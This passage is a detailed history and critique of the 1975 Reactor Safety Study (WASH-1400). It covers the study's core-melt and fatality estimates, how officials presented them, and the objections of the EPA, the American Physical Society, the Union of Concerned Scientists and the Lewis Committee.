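A chance of one in 200 per year is about a 5 percent chance of a meltdown within ten years. With the summary's error factor of 5 in either direction, the ten-year chance runs from about 1 percent to about 22 percent. In April 1975, Frank von Hippel, a physicist advising a House subcommittee, put the draft's result in this form, giving a roughly 10 percent chance of a meltdown among 100 reactors in a decade (U.S. House of Representatives, *Oversight Hearings on Nuclear Energy*, 1975). The draft's figure works out at nearer 6 percent, but either number would have been more useful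 to a member of Congress considering the coming decade than one in 20,000.

Rasmussen's team followed the core-melt figure with a table of the "most likely" consequences, which were less than one death, less than one injury and less than $1 million of property damage. These figures describe the typical melt in the team's calculation, but most of the risk came from less typical ones. According to the summary's other figures, one melt in five would do at least $150 million of damage and force people to leave at least 20 square miles. The worst would cause 3,300 early deaths and $14 billion of damage, and force people to leave 290 square miles for a longer period. The damage estimates left out the wrecked reactor and the cost of replacing its electricity.

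### Deaths within a year

The team compared reactors with other sources of disaster in charts and a table. Most of the table appears here, and its figures are average intervals between events in the United States.

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane crash | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Fire | 7 years | 200 years |
| Explosion | 16 years | 120 years |
| Toxic gas | 100 years | 1,000 years |
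| Hurricane | 5 years | 25 years |
| Earthquake | 20 years | 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

The four man-made hazards together would cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people about once every 67 years, roughly 15,000 times as often as the reactors would. This fits the summary's statement that other events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.

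These comparisons cover only people who would die soon after the accident. In a footnote on the first page, the team explains that it did this for consistency, since nobody had data on the delayed deaths caused by fires or airplane crashes. The reason is fair, but the omission matters much more for reactors. Most of the deaths from a large release of radioactivity would be cancers over the following decades, whereas an airplane crash kills nearly all its victims at once.

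The team reported delayed cancers on page 10 as a yearly rate. It estimated that an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year would cause 170 fatal cancers a year in an exposed population of 10 million, which would normally have 17,000 a year. The team expected most of the cancers to occur over a few decades. At 170 a year for 30 years, the total is about 5,000 deaths, but the summary does not give this figure. Critics soon argued that even this total was too low.

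Stated as a yearly rate, the harm is a 1 percent rise in cancer deaths, which the team said would be hard to detect. That is true and useful to an epidemiologist, but deaths that nobody can trace to the accident are still part of its harm. By the summary's figures, an accident of this probability would cause fewer than ten early deaths, so it would not appear on the charts, which begin at ten deaths.

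Counting delayed deaths changes the comparison considerably. An accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year has a probability of one in 10,000 per year across 100 reactors. If such an accident would eventually kill 5,000 people, then accidents causing 1,000 or more deaths in total would be at least 100 times as frequent as the table shows. Other man-made disasters of that size would be at most about 150 times as frequent as reactor accidents, instead of about 15,000 times. Reactors would still look safer, and some readers would reasonably give less weight to a cancer late in life than to a death in a fire. But they needed the total to make that judgment, and had to work it out themselves.

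### One in five billion

A table on page 3 lists an American's yearly chance of dying from various causes. The chance is 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles, 1 in 25,000 for fires, 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 5 billion for accidents at 100 nuclear plants. The summary later describes the nuclear figure as the risk to someone living in the general vicinity of a reactor.

On page 9 the team estimated that each year, among the 15 million people who lived within 25 miles of a current or planned reactor site, car accidents would kill 4,200, lightning 8 and reactor accidents 2. Two deaths among 15 million people is a yearly risk of 1 in 7.5 million, nearly 700 times the figure on page 3. Lightning is four times as likely as a reactor accident to kill a given person according to page 9, but 2,500 times as likely according to page 3.

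The summary does not explain the difference, but delayed cancers probably account for it. A risk of 1 in 5 billion for each of 15 million people comes to 0.003 deaths a year. The summary's probabilities for accidents with 10, 100 and 1,000 early deaths imply roughly the same average, so the figure on page 3 seems to count only early deaths. Delayed deaths are far more numerous. The one-in-a-million accident alone would add half a death a year across 100 reactors (5,000 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000). Both tables use "fatality" or "fatalities" without qualification, and the NRC quoted the smaller risk to the press.

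The one in 5 billion figure is also an average. A radioactive cloud thins as it travels, and only a high dose kills soon after exposure, so a family living a mile from the plant faced a much higher risk of early death than a family 20 miles away. People near a plant with a weakness like Surry's shared diesel generator would also have faced an above-average risk.

### Calculated risks beside counted ones

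The table of disasters combines two kinds of number. The interval between airplane crashes comes from crash records, and a few years' experience would expose a tenfold error. The reactor figure comes from event trees and fault trees, and experience could not confirm it for centuries. Rasmussen's team acknowledged that it had calculated the probability of some events because nobody had ever observed one. The table still puts both kinds of number in the same columns, and Wellock identifies this pairing as one of the main things critics attacked.

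The uncertainty appears only in the notes under the charts. For reactor accidents, the notes give a factor of 5 either way on probability and a factor of 4 either way on the number of deaths. For the largest natural and man-made disasters on record, the true probability could be 20 times lower or 5 times higher than shown. The probability range was therefore 25-fold for reactor accidents that nobody had seen, compared with 100-fold for the worst disasters that had actually happened. The wider range is sensible because a single extreme event is poor evidence of how often such events occur, but it makes the narrower range for reactor accidents hard to justify.

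In the team's defense, a factor of 5 hardly matters to a comparison in which reactors are safer by a factor of 10,000, and even a factor of 100 would leave them safer. A reader who wanted to know only whether reactors killed more people than fires could ignore the notes. The uncertainty mattered more to anyone who used the core-melt figure by itself, or who suspected that the team had missed a whole class of accidents, which the factor of 5 did not cover.

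The meteor comparison became the best known, probably because it is easy to picture. The Study estimated that 100 plants had a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident causing 1,000 or more early deaths, which happened to equal the chance of a meteor killing as many people in an American population center. People who repeated this often changed its meaning. In January 1979, *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast of public television's The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, told viewers that "a serious nuclear accident" was about as likely as a meteor hitting a city. On the Study's figures, a core melt was 5,000 times more likely than a meteor strike that deadly.

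Opponents of nuclear power also misremembered the summary. WISE International, an antinuclear group, says the summary claimed that a person was more likely to be hit by a meteorite than harmed by a reactor accident. The Online Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, a personal essay, gives a similar version about being killed. The summary contains no estimate of an individual's chance of being hit by a meteorite.

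### What the team conceded

The summary was more careful than its reputation suggests. At the end of the opening section, the team declined to judge whether the risk was acceptable and wrote that "a broader segment of society" should decide. This showed restraint, because Starr had meant his 1969 comparisons to help answer that question.

The team also admitted that there was "no way of proving" that it had included every accident sequence that mattered. In the same answer, it said it was highly confident that it had, and that it was unlikely to have overlooked anything that would significantly change the overall risk. It cited more than 20 years of work on reactor accidents and the fact that a large release requires the fuel to melt, which narrows the search. Even so, analysts must still find all the ways the fuel could melt.

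The warning against applying the core-melt figure to 1,000 reactors was also sound, but one-sided. The team allowed for future reactors being safer, but the summary does not mention that some might be less safe than the two plants studied.

### How officials and industry used the numbers

Officials used the Study well before it had any results. According to Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman at the time of the Lewis Committee's report, the AEC told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in August 1972 that the work would inform its recommendations on renewing the Price-Anderson Act. In September 1973, almost a year before the draft appeared, Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that WASH-740's estimates were "far from reality" and that he expected his own report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. Wellock adds that the AEC began adding a sentence to its environmental impact statements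 saying that the Study would deal with the probability of the worst accidents.

The AEC sent out the draft for comment on August 20, 1974. *Nuclear Safety* (1974), in the August 24 issue of Science News, reported in its headline that the study "finds risks small".

Congress was then deciding whether to extend Price-Anderson, which capped the damages payable after a nuclear accident at $560 million. Some members did not want to commit to a long extension before they knew the Study's results. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Liability* (1974) records that the House voted 267 to 138 against an amendment to end the extension in 1979 instead of 1987. According to a White House file in the Ford Library, Congress settled on a bill that ran to 1982. Unusually, the extension would take effect only after the Joint Committee had submitted an evaluation of the Study and Congress had had 30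 days to reject the extension.

President Gerald Ford vetoed the bill on October 12, 1974. In *Veto of Atomic Energy Act Amendments*, Ford (1974) objected on constitutional grounds that Congress was asking for his approval before it had given its own. He did not object to using the Study. The condition was fairly sensible for a new and untested calculation, since it obliged Congress to look at an evaluation first. Morris Udall, the Arizona congressman who chaired the House subcommittee, later complained on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that supporters had used the Study to help pass the Price-Anderson extension, as an assurance that "all is well". The Online Gadfly essay claims that officials rushed the summary to Congress and the press ahead of the full report to help pass the extension. The essay is weak evidence, and Lewis said on the same broadcast as Udall that the summary and the report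 came out together.

The NRC was supposed to leave the AEC's promotional role behind. Its chairman, William Anders, told Udall's subcommittee in April 1975 that NRC members must be neither "apologists for" nor "antagonists of nuclear power". The Energy Research and Development Administration inherited the AEC's promotional work. At the same hearings, Robert Thorne, who was responsible for nuclear energy there, submitted a table called "Risk of fatality by various causes", almost the same title as the summary's table. In August, IEEE Spectrum (1975), a magazine for electrical engineers, published an article by Rasmussen on how to quantify reactor risks.

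The NRC announced the final Study on October 30, 1975, in a press release that Hendrie quotes at length. The chairman called the Study "a soundly based and impressive work" and repeated its conclusion that the risk was very low compared with other natural and man-made risks. The release gave the 1 in 5 billion figure without mentioning that it was uncertain and left out delayed deaths. It also said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely "to produce fatal accidents" than other man-made activities, although the team had made that comparison only for accidents that kill large numbers of people. Two weeks later, Science News' *Final Nuclear Study* (1975) reported the result under the headline "Risks Still Low".

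The electricity industry had reason to publicize the figures, as several state and local governments were considering moratoriums on nuclear plants. "Nuclear power: safe by any measure", an article by the Study's main investigator in the trade magazine *Electric Perspectives*, presented the safety case in plain terms for that debate. Udall set out his doubts about the Study in a letter of June 14, 1976, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1976), the NRC's independent safety advisers, replied a month later. Udall said afterward that he had been troubled to see a commission that the public expected to be impartial, and to some extent the industry, claiming more for the report than it justified.

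## Critics of the Study and the dispute over delayed deaths, 1974–1977

The argument over the Study began with the draft of August 1974. About 90 organizations and individuals sent Rasmussen's team some 1,800 pages of comments. The team had invited many of them to comment, including reactor manufacturers, government agencies and opponents of nuclear power. It published its answers as Appendix XI of the final Study, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975).

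The critics changed the team's estimates of harm much more than its estimates of probability. The team wrote an almost entirely new appendix on the consequences of accidents. It changed the probability estimates by adding the calculation for fires after the Browns Ferry fire and revising the figure for one other type of accident. This is probably partly because some mistakes are easier to demonstrate than others. A critic with the right data could show that the draft had a radiation dose wrong, but one who suspected that the analysts had missed an accident had to identify it, because the team did not answer objections unsupported by facts or analysis.

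### Doubts about the probabilities

The AEC's regulatory staff, who licensed the plants, reviewed the draft in November 1974 and were broadly favorable. They agreed that the risk was very low, and thought core melts were substantially rarer than the draft estimated, partly because the analysts treated partial equipment failures as complete ones. They also found faults that made the risk look too small. Using medians instead of means lowered the accident probabilities by a factor of about two. The team had calculated the uncertainty in its accident probabilities but only asserted it for its final risk figures. The reviewers thought the draft had not examined earthquakes closely enough to justify leaving them out. They added that the result was "only as good as human imagination has permitted", since there was too little experience to reveal what the analysts had missed.

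The final Study included an estimate for earthquakes, but the team kept the median. If the reviewers are right that the average was about twice the median, the average chance of a core melt was nearer one in 10,000 per reactor-year than one in 20,000.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commented on the draft in late 1974 and again in August 1975. For the second round it hired a contractor, Intermountain Technologies, and examined more than a dozen areas in detail. It found errors and omissions, but only one could significantly raise the overall risk estimate, by as much as a factor of two. This was the estimate of how often a boiling water reactor would fail to shut down after a transient. If the control rods do not go in, operators can stop the chain reaction by injecting a liquid that absorbs neutrons. The draft put the chance that they would fail to do this at 3 percent. Rasmussen's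 team accepted that the figure was wrong and changed it to 10 percent, which tripled the probability of these accidents.

The EPA also wanted much more evidence for the claim that common-cause failures added little to the risk, and cited Browns Ferry, where one fire had disabled several safety systems at two reactors. The team agreed that its explanation had been scattered and hard to follow, and wrote a new overview. It still held that such failures mattered little, because it put the chance of a melt from fires at only about 20 percent of the chance from all other causes. This estimate is a better answer to the question about fires than to the one about common causes, since the analysts had calculated the fire risk only after a fire had occurred.

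The American Physical Society had meanwhile set up its own study of reactor safety, with money from the AEC and the National Science Foundation. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the group of a dozen scientists and engineers, which included von Hippel. It released its results in April 1975, and a summary, *Nuclear reactor safety*, appeared in Physics Today that July. The group found no reason for substantial short-term concern about reactor safety. It had not checked the Study's probabilities independently. It thought event trees and fault trees could be useful for comparing the strengths and weaknesses of a design, but based on their experience with very low probabilities, its members did not "now have confidence" in the absolute values of the Study's probabilities.

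Rasmussen's team called this doubt "somewhat understandable" and replied that the fault trees carried less weight than the physicists supposed. The probability of most important accidents had the form:

P(initiating failure) × P(safety systems fail) × P(containment fails) × P(weather) × P(population).

The team said that the first, fourth and fifth terms came from experience and measured data. Only the second, generally about one in 100, came from fault trees. The containment term was about one in ten. The engineering calculation therefore contributed a factor of only about one in 1,000, which is much easier to believe than one in a billion.

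This answer works well for some accidents. Small pipe breaks at Surry occur about once in 1,000 reactor-years and cause 20 melts per million reactor-years, so the safety systems fail about one time in 50. The answer does not fit accidents that begin with an ordinary shutdown. In the blackout at Surry, the fault tree gave the auxiliary feedwater system a failure probability of 0.00015. At Peach Bottom, the most common route to a melt depended on a calculated chance of 1.6 in a million that every means of removing decay heat would fail. The frequency of the initiating event was not always well measured either, since the team's own error factor for large pipe breaks was about 10. The physicists' doubt therefore applied most strongly to Peach Bottom, where transients accounted for nearly all the risk.

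The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electric utilities, also commented on the draft at the team's invitation. The team did not include EPRI among the six reviewers whose comments it summarized separately.

### Whether the comparisons implied that the risk was acceptable

The EPA's "major reservation" was about the presentation. It accepted that the team had made no explicit judgment about whether the risk was acceptable, but thought the charts were likely to suggest one to an average reader. It also considered the comparisons inaccurate because they set calculated risks beside risks known from experience, left delayed deaths out of the totals and showed no uncertainty. The EPA asked the team to state more prominently that comparing risks was only a first step toward deciding whether to accept them.

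Rasmussen's team found this partly contradictory, since the EPA had conceded that the draft contained no judgment of acceptability. The team said the charts were there to give perspective, because most people do not consciously think about very unlikely events. It added the uncertainty ranges to the comparison charts and agreed that comparing early deaths with delayed ones would be inaccurate. It did not directly answer the objection to mixing calculated and observed risks.

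The team said it had no figures for delayed deaths from other hazards because models could predict cancers from radiation but not from air pollution or chemicals. It called its comparison with the normal number of cancers fair because some epidemiologists attributed most normal cancers to the environment. The data were indeed lacking, but the team could still have shown the reactor's delayed deaths on the chart and noted that the other curves omitted them. That would have made the comparison unfavorable to reactors, but readers could have allowed for the omission, whereas the published charts gave them no figures for delayed deaths.

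### Cesium and the people who stay

Most of the people a reactor accident would kill would receive far less than a lethal dose. In the final Study, the one-in-a-million accident causes about 5,000 delayed deaths among 10 million people. At the team's rate of about 100 deaths per million man-rem, 5,000 deaths correspond to 50 million man-rem, or an average of 5 rem per person, which is far too little to make anyone ill at the time. People would receive much of this dose over many years by living on lightly contaminated land, and the total is large because so many people would be exposed.

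The estimate therefore depends heavily on how long the contamination lasts. One of the main contaminants is cesium-137, which takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. The dose to people living on the land falls faster, because rain washes some of the cesium away and some sinks into the soil. Analysts represent this with a weathering half-life, the time in which these processes halve the exposure. If they choose too short a half-life, they leave out most of the later dose.

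Lewis's physics group recalculated the long-term harm and estimated substantially more delayed cancers and more loss of land than the draft had. It used the draft's releases and basic references on the biological effects of radiation, so the disagreement was mainly over how much radiation people would receive. The largest differences came from people living in places with too little contamination for the draft to assume that they would leave. The physicists asked the study team to redo its analysis, and by the time their summary appeared, they had heard that the team was considering substantial revisions.

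The final Study's estimate of the average number of delayed cancers was about seven times the draft's. The team attributed the increase mainly to correcting an error in the weathering half-life it had assigned to cesium. If the factor of seven also applied to the one-in-a-million accident, the draft would have estimated about 700 delayed deaths for it, compared with 5,000 in the final Study. The same correction multiplied the area needing decontamination by five and the area people would have to leave by ten. A new organ-by-organ method of calculating early illnesses increased the estimate of those illnesses sixfold.

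In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appendix, the team described these changes inconsistently. It wrote that all but one of the final estimates fell within the draft's error band, a factor of 3 in either direction, but then listed four increases larger than that. The team had moved several estimates outside its stated range in little more than a year, without any reactor accident to learn from. This was early evidence that its ranges were too narrow, at least for consequences.

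The team also said the revisions did not change its basic conclusion that reactor risks were small compared with other risks. The largest revision could not have affected the charts, because they left out delayed cancers.

### How the Lewis Committee judged the health estimates

The cesium error was no longer an issue when Lewis's second group, the Lewis Committee, examined the final Study in 1977 and 1978. The committee asked whether the estimates of death from a given dose covered the range of respectable expert opinion. The Study team had relied on an advisory group of physicians, geneticists and other specialists, and had asked them to be realistic. This was unfamiliar work for people who had mostly helped to set protection standards, which properly err on the side of caution.

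For early deaths, the committee looked at a measure called the LD-50/60, the dose that kills half of those exposed within 60 days. The team had used three values, depending on medical care:

| Treatment | LD-50/60 |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 340 rads |
| Supportive | 510 rads |
| "Heroic", including bone marrow transplants | 1,050 rads |

Rasmussen's team assumed that the whole country's medical resources would go to the victims, and so used a median lethal dose of 510 rads. The committee thought this as reasonable as any other value, although expert opinion on supportive treatment ranged from about 400 to 600 rads. A value of 400 would double the number of early deaths and 600 would halve it. The assumption about treatment mattered more, because about three times as many people would die with minimal care. The committee considered a national medical response likely, but noted that nobody had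 shown they could provide one or even planned it well. If early deaths also tripled in the Study's worst case, they would rise from 3,300 to about 10,000.

The committee had similar doubts about evacuation. Most of the early deaths in the Study came from cases of "ineffective evacuation", in which people were still there when the radioactive cloud arrived and most of them left within the next four hours. The team assumed that a third of evacuations would be ineffective. The committee thought it quite possible that the average evacuation would be this slow, which would also triple the early deaths. Each change alone is within the team's uncertainty factor of 4 for early deaths, but together they would multiply the deaths by about nine. They could well occur together, since a slow evacuation would leave hospitals with more patients than they could support.

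Another revision had worked in the opposite direction. In the draft, most early deaths came from inhaled radioactive material. In the final Study, inhalation was a minor cause, because the team had adopted lower figures for both the dose people would receive from it and the effect of that dose. The dose figures apparently came from a set made specifically for the team, and as far as the committee knew, neither the main national nor the main international standard-setting body had reviewed them.

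The main dispute over delayed cancers was how the risk changes as exposed people get older. Rasmussen's team used an absolute-risk model, in which a given dose adds a certain number of cancers regardless of how common cancer already is. In a relative-risk model, the dose raises the existing cancer rate by some percentage. Because cancer is much more common in old age, the relative-risk model predicts more deaths, especially if the increase lasts for life. The committee calculated that applying this model to every kind of cancer would raise the Study's estimates by a factor of about 1.5 if the effect lasted 30 years and by a factor of 4 if it lasted for life.

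The best evidence came from survivors of the atomic bombs and from uranium miners, most of whom were still alive, so nobody could yet decide between the models. Leukemia, and possibly bone cancer, seemed to decline after about 30 years, as the team had assumed, but many other cancers showed no sign of a decline. The committee, whose members were not biologists, would not choose between the models, but it considered the Study's account incomplete because it left out the possibility that the relative-risk model was better for some cancers.

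The team had also reduced the number of cancers it expected from small doses received slowly, in some cases to a fifth of the number from the same dose received quickly. The National Academy of Sciences had made no such reduction in an influential 1972 report, though it acknowledged that this might well overstate the risk. The committee found that most radiobiologists favored some reduction but disagreed about how much and when to apply it. It was more skeptical of the team's assumption that radioactive iodine was only a tenth as harmful to the thyroid as X-rays. Another possible explanation for the results the team cited was that the iodine had destroyed the thyroid tissue before it could develop nodules.

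The committee judged that an upper limit about 5 times the Study's cancer estimates, and certainly no more than 10 times, would cover most of the disagreement among scientists. Rasmussen's team had set the upper limit at 3 times. For the one-in-a-million accident, the team's range reached about 15,000 deaths, while the committee's would reach 25,000 or, at the very most, 50,000. The committee thought the advisers had made a full and honest effort but represented too narrow a range of opinion, which made the stated uncertainty too small. It also pointed out that scientists understood cancers caused by radiation far better than those caused by almost any chemical, which is a fair defense of the team's comparisons.

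### The Union of Concerned Scientists and the saboteur

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a Cambridge, Massachusetts, group critical of the nuclear industry, had commented on the draft jointly with the Sierra Club. Its book-length review of the final version, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), came out after the NRC had agreed to a review of its own. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths* (1977), the group wrote that there might be a 1 percent chance of an accident that would kill nearly 100,000 people, mostly through cancer. It recommended that the country reassess its nuclear program.

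Part of the gap between this claim and the Study comes from the number of reactors. The group also discussed a future with as many as 1,000 plants. By the Study's figures, 1,000 reactors running for ten years would have about a 1 percent chance of an accident whose odds are one in a million per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team had warned against applying its results to so many reactors because later ones should be safer. The larger disagreement is over the number of deaths. The group's figure is about 20 times the Study's central estimate for such an accident and about twice the top of the Lewis Committee's range.

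The group's argument about sabotage was more original. Well-prepared saboteurs could cause a melt, and could choose a reactor near a large city and a day when the wind was blowing toward it. Rasmussen's team had answered that sabotage would do no more harm than the worst accident in the Study. Even if that is true, the worst accident was extremely rare in the Study largely because a severe release, bad weather and a dense population had to coincide by chance. Saboteurs could plan for all three, so the rarity of the accident was no reason to dismiss sabotage as a source of risk. The physicists had asked in 1975 for a careful study of the problem, although they too saw no way to estimate how likely an attack was.

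### Udall asks for a new summary

Udall held hearings on the Study in June 1976, and in January 1977 the staff of his subcommittee published a report called *Observations on the Reactor Safety Study*. On March 14 he sent it to Marcus Rowden, by then the NRC's chairman, and asked him to convene a group to write a new executive summary. He wanted the group to report directly to the commissioners and to include critics of the Study and people from outside the NRC.

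Rowden agreed to the group but declined to have it write a new summary. He argued that the existing summary represented the views of the people who had written it, and that a second one by other authors would not change that. He proposed that the group instead review the published criticism of the Study and later developments in risk assessment, to help the NRC decide how to use such methods in regulation. Udall still believed that the summary gave a misleading impression of how certain and comprehensive the conclusions were. In a letter of June 13 he dropped his request for a new one, but insisted that the group concentrate on "what the Reactor Safety Study does and does not tell us about reactor safety".

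Harold Lewis, whom the NRC had asked to chair the group, then wrote to Udall. He also considered the summary defective, but thought that rewriting it would be a "futile gesture" and that the group could do more good by clarifying the Study's achievements and limits. He did not guarantee that the outcome would support anyone's current views, including those of the NRC and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

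The NRC approved the group's charter on June 30, 1977. Saul Levine, who had run the Study from day to day and now directed the NRC's research, had recruited Lewis, and the two had redrafted the charter and drawn up the list of members. Surprisingly, the NRC gave this role to someone with so much at stake in the result. The membership was nevertheless fairly balanced. Besides Lewis and von Hippel, it included Robert Budnitz of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, who had also served on the physicists' study; Herbert Kouts, who had directed reactor safety research at the AEC; Walter Loewenstein, who was in charge of safety at EPRI; William Rowe of the EPA; and Fredrik Zachariasen, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology.

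The group first met in August 1977 and expected to finish in about six months, but took a little over a year. Before the group finished, Budnitz accepted a post at the NRC as Levine's deputy. In May 1978 Lewis wrote to the NRC's new chairman, Joseph Hendrie, that some people would think Budnitz could no longer judge the Study fairly. Lewis disagreed, and pointed out that other members, on both sides, had prior views far more open to criticism. He argued that the group as a whole needed to be balanced, but that each member did not need to be neutral. Budnitz stayed, and the group delivered its report on September 7, 1978.

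## Why the Lewis Committee found the error bands too narrow, 1977–1978

The NRC's charter asked the committee to clarify the achievements and limits of the Study, assess the reviewers' comments and the team's answers, study the current state of risk assessment, and recommend whether and how the NRC should use it in regulation. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) followed a year of study and testimony. The committee considered only the final version of the Study, because to examine the draft would be "to study history, not reactor safety".

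The NRC had chosen the seven members for their technical expertise and to include critics of the Study, defenders of it and people who had taken no position. This makes their agreement about the error bands more persuasive. Von Hippel, who had criticized the Study since 1975, and Loewenstein of EPRI, the electric utilities' research institute, both signed the finding. Von Hippel recorded his disagreement with several other passages, but no member recorded any disagreement with this one.

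The committee thought it incorrect to call event trees and fault trees fundamentally flawed, because they are only a way of applying logic. Their two-way branches do not suit a valve that leaks or a fire that can be of any size, but the committee found the main difficulties in the data, the statistics, and the way the study team had modeled the plants and combined the accident sequences.

### The square-root bounding model

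The most heated argument was about common-cause failures. The analysts often had no data on the probability of these failures and no proper way to calculate it. In such cases, WASH-1400 used what it called the square-root bounding model. The analysts chose one simplified model that gave a very low probability and another that gave a high one, then took the square root of the product of the two probabilities.

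The procedure starts from a sound formula. Suppose that several models might describe a system. Let P(M) be the probability of failure according to model M, and let Q(M) be the analysts' degree of belief that M is the right model. If the list covers every possibility and the models do not overlap, the probability of failure is the average of their answers, weighted by belief:

P = Σ P(M) × Q(M)

The committee accepted this. In practice, though, nobody could list all the models, so the team used only two. It assumed that belief was spread between and around them in a lognormal curve, with the two models at equal distances from the middle. The middle of the curve is then:

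P = √(P(lower model) × P(upper model))

The committee's example was the probability that three particular adjacent control rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail to go in. In practice, a single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. The lower model treated the three rods as independent, which gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. The upper model assumed that one failure in a hundred is due to something that stops all the rods, which gives 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The team used the square root of the product of these two results, 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

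"The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," Lewis and colleagues wrote. They considered the lower figure, 10⁻¹², absurd, and saw no reason to think that the upper figure, 10⁻⁶, was as far above the truth as the lower one was below it. They also saw no reason to use a lognormal curve, which gave a result of 10⁻⁹. A normal curve would have given the ordinary average of the two figures, 5 × 10⁻⁷, which the committee rounded to one in a million. The choice of curve, for which the team had no evidence, therefore changed the result by a factor of 500 to 1,000.

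The square root gives the absurd model as much influence as the plausible one. With four rods instead of three, the lower figure would have dropped to 10⁻¹⁶ and the upper figure would have stayed at 10⁻⁶. The estimate would have fallen a hundredfold, to 10⁻¹¹, even though in the upper model a shared cause would still stop all the rods just as often. The ordinary average would hardly have changed.

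The first formula gives a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ if the two models are the only possibilities and the analysts think them equally likely. To get the team's answer of 10⁻⁹, they would have to be 99.9 percent sure that the rods had no common cause of failure. That confidence is hard to defend, because a shared defect had already disabled the scram relays at a West German reactor.

The procedure also fails under the team's own assumption of a lognormal curve. If the two models' estimates are the ends of a 90 percent range, the error factor is 1,000 and the square root of their product is the median. But the first formula calls for the mean, which for a curve this wide is about 6,700 times the median, or roughly 7 in a million. That is higher than the upper model's estimate, so the curve could not have described the analysts' beliefs well.

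This calculation attracted so much criticism because it was mathematically definite, and critics could show exactly what was wrong with it. In most of the other disputes, each side could only say that the other was mistaken. The committee did not think the calculation mattered more to the Study's conclusions than many others. It was more annoyed by the response of some NRC staff, and criticized their "stubborn defense of this indefensible calculation".

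### An estimate from one real failure

The committee thought the team could probably have done better, and pointed to an April 1978 NRC staff report on failures to scram. The staff had started from the West German case at the Kahl plant, a boiling water reactor of American design. The scram relays were supposed to spring open when the current was cut, but all the new ones failed to do so because their plastic coating had not cured properly.

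The staff counted this as one failure of a whole scram system in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, or about 1.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. A failure does harm only if the reactor needs to scram before anyone finds the defect. With monthly tests, a defect would go unnoticed for two weeks on average. The probability that the system would be out of action at a given moment is therefore:

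1/659 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000.

With a failure probability of 6 in 100,000 per attempt and the committee's assumption of about six significant transients a year, a reactor would fail to scram when needed about once in 3,000 years. The committee calculated that this probability was four to five times the Study's figure, which must then have been about 1.3 in 100,000. The Study's list of accidents gives a smaller figure for Peach Bottom, one in a million, which appears to allow for the operators' other way of stopping the reaction, a neutron-absorbing liquid that the team expected to fail one time in ten.

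An estimate from one event is uncertain. A single failure in 659 reactor-years is reasonably consistent with a true rate anywhere from a twentieth of the observed rate to nearly five times as high. The committee also warned that the failure might be a fluke, since so many rare events are possible that some are bound to happen. However, engineers had found and corrected a similar problem at the Monticello plant in Minnesota before the plant started up, which makes a fluke less likely.

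At Peach Bottom, failures to shut down caused about 10 of the 30 or so core melts per million reactor-years. Multiplying that 10 by four or five would about double the plant's total. In the weighted average with Surry, it would raise the overall estimate from about 50 to about 60 per million, or from one in 20,000 to roughly one in 16,000. The most criticized piece of statistics in the Study therefore had a modest effect on its best-known number. It had a larger effect on the uncertainty, because the calculation reduced a millionfold disagreement between two models to a single number.

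Lewis and colleagues recommended giving bounds in such cases instead of a single estimate. The bounds should be narrow enough to be useful, which would exclude anything like the independent-rod model. Analysts should test the bounds by trying different methods of calculation, and carry them through the later stages to see how much they affect the conclusion.

### Lognormal curves and expert judgment

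The committee was more forgiving of another practice that critics had attacked, the study team's habit of fitting lognormal curves to nearly all its data, including some that did not look lognormal "in the least". In some cases, all the measured points lay on one side of the fitted curve, which the committee attributed to time pressure or careless drafting. In others, there were too few points to tell whether any curve fitted. The committee still judged that none of the fits it had seen was likely to be wrong by more than a factor of two or three, and it accepted the lognormal curve as a fair summary of most of the data.

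The Lewis Committee also criticized the control-rod calculation. The WASH-1400 team had found that the shape of the assumed probability distribution made little difference to its results. That was probably true for most components, whose plausible values spanned a factor of 10 to 100. For the control rods, they spanned a factor of a million, so the result depended heavily on the shape chosen.

The other practice was the use of subjective probabilities, which rest on someone's judgment. The committee thought them necessary and legitimate. It gave the example of horse racing, where the final odds come from the opinions of handicappers and bettors and, over many races, closely match the results. The Study's experts were in a similar position because they knew the equipment. They estimated how often a valve or a switch would fail, and nobody guessed the probability of a core melt directly.

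The comparison with bettors has a limit, which the committee partly recognized. They find out within minutes whether they were right, and they have bet on thousands of races. Judgment can go badly wrong where there is no experience, as with the committee's example of a reactor vessel bursting. The committee wanted the study team to identify such cases clearly and to be especially cautious with any result that depended on them.

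The committee applied a similar standard to the team's models, accepting their use as long as the analysts estimated and reported the uncertainty that came with the choice. An analyst often has to assume a formula for how failures or repairs are distributed over time, and most reasonable formulas give similar answers. But the team had used an exponential curve for repair times, which allows repairs to take almost no time, although every real repair takes some minimum time.

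The Study's labeling of its numbers bothered the committee most. Readers often could not tell whether a number was a measurement, a judgment or a model output. The committee found this "quite annoying" and thought the team could have avoided a good deal of criticism by being more precise.

### Thin data and two plants

Some of the Study's input data were "very skimpy", in the committee's words, and the team had derived entire distributions from only a few points. The committee accepted the use of these data because there was nothing else, but objected that the Study had not carried the large uncertainty in such distributions through the whole calculation.

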